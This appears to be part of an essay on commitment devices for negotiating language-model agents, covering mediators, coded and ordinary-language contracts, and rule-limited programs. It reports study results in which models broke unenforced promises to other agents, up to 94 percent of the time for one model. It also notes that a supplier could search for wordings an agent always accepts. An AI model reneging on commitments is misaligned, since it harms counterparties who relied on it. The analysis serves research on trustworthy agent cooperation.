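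Mediation and contracts, the two arrangements that bind the players, did best before selection. Repetition did nearly as well after selection had made the weaker models rare, so a binding rule helps most when an agent can't choose whom it deals with. Reputation did badly, although in theory it can also support cooperation. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but still picked at random to "stay unpredictable", and so lost the benefit of the mediator.

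In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) let pairs of language model agents negotiate the terms of their own contracts. In the earlier experiments they describe, from 2023 and 2024, agents could bargain only over a parameter of a fixed contract, or over changes to their rewards in the game Minecraft.

The agents cross a board of red and blue squares and pay a chip of the matching colour for each step. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. They can promise to pay for each other's later steps, but nothing enforces the promise. Without contracts, the six models broke 32 percent of these promises on average. The rate ranged from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for Qwen3-30B.

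The researchers then tried three kinds of contract. In the coded contract, the players approved a structured list of squares and which player would give up chips for each, and the software moved the chips. A player who didn't have the chips it owed scored zero. In the ordinary-language contract, the negotiation itself was the contract. A judge model reread it at every turn to decide whether it covered the move. In the points contract, a player could promise the other up to 20 of the points it would earn by reaching the goal, and the software transferred them at the end. When one player could finish alone, points contracts were often lopsided, and in 39 percent of cases only one player was due any points.

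On boards where neither player could finish alone, both players finished in 61 percent of games without a contract, 79 percent with the coded contract and 46 percent with the ordinary-language one. The judge was highly accurate, so its mistakes don't explain the lower rate with ordinary-language contracts. The two kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to finish, but agents with ordinary-language contracts made half as many further deals. When these agents turned down a trade, they nearly always cited the contract.

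When one player could finish alone, coded contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 percent but did not significantly change the stronger player's. A commitment device can therefore work as intended and still give the stronger side little reason to sign. All six models date from 2025, and each played only against a copy of itself, so the percentages may not hold for current agents or pairs of different models.

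### What each device fixes and who can check it

| Device | What it fixes | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rule on a rented model | At most the provider's current settings | The provider |
| Decoding rule on an open-weight model | The reply to each exact text | Anyone with the full input and a matching setup |
| Announcement | Nothing | Anyone who sees the action afterwards |
| Short program | The action for every input it accepts | Anyone who can read or run it |
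| Published mediator | The actions of those who delegate | All players, in advance |
| Coded contract | Transfers when listed events occur | Both parties |
| Ordinary-language contract | The terms as a judge reads them | Both parties can read it, but they may not foresee a ruling |

All of these devices except the announcement need someone to stop the operator from replacing or bypassing them. *Conditional Recall* notes that legal contracts are expensive to enforce and that mediators may pursue their own interests. For example, a mediator that sells its services to both sides might favour the one that brings it more business.

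### Small programs and open-ended deals

For a decision with few possible inputs, a small program is a better commitment device than fixed decoding. For example, a buyer could publish a rule that accepts any offer of the standard machine at $16,000 or less with delivery within ten days and declines everything else. Only the program can accept an offer, so a language model can discuss it with the supplier at any temperature.

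The supplier can check the rule by reading one sentence. Rewording the offer doesn't change the result, because the program takes only the product, price and delivery date as input. The program has no near-tied tokens that rounding could flip, and the rule still works after the provider retires the model. Running the program in trusted hardware or proving its result takes far less computation than doing the same for a model with billions of parameters.

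Many deals don't fit such a rule. Suppose the supplier has run out of the standard machine and offers a better one for $16,400 with two years of free repairs. The program rejects the offer, even if the buyer would have gladly taken it. The buyer can add fields for repairs and payment terms, but the next supplier may offer something else. Wyse and colleagues accept that coded contracts may do less well where the parties can't foresee every outcome. Operators use language models largely because the models can handle unexpected offers.

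That is a good reason to keep the model involved, but it doesn't make fixed decoding a good commitment. Greedy decoding assigns an answer to the unusual offer, but a supplier can't work out that answer in advance without a copy of the agent, and a supplier who has a copy can search for a wording the agent will accept.

It is better to let the program set limits and the model decide within them. For example, the buyer's program could let the model accept unusual offers of up to $17,000. A supplier that finds a wording the model always accepts could then charge at most $17,000. If the machine is as described and worth $20,000 to the buyer, the buyer still gains at least $3,000. The supplier can also be sure that the buyer will never pay more than the limit, though not that any particular unusual offer will succeed. That may be as much commitment as the two sides can expect for offers that nobody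 foresaw.

The program also needs reliable information. In the board game, the software tracks each player's position. A program that pays for a machine on delivery depends on someone to report that the machine arrived and works, and the two sides may disagree about that.

Fixed decoding has a more promising use in settling such disputes. If a language model acts as judge, the losing side will want to run it again to seek a different ruling. The parties could agree in advance on an open-weight judge, its prompt and a repeatable setup, then take the seed from a public beacon after both have submitted their evidence. Each side could then replay the ruling, but neither could keep rerunning the judge until it won. The judge could still misread the contract, and the seed could still decide a close case.
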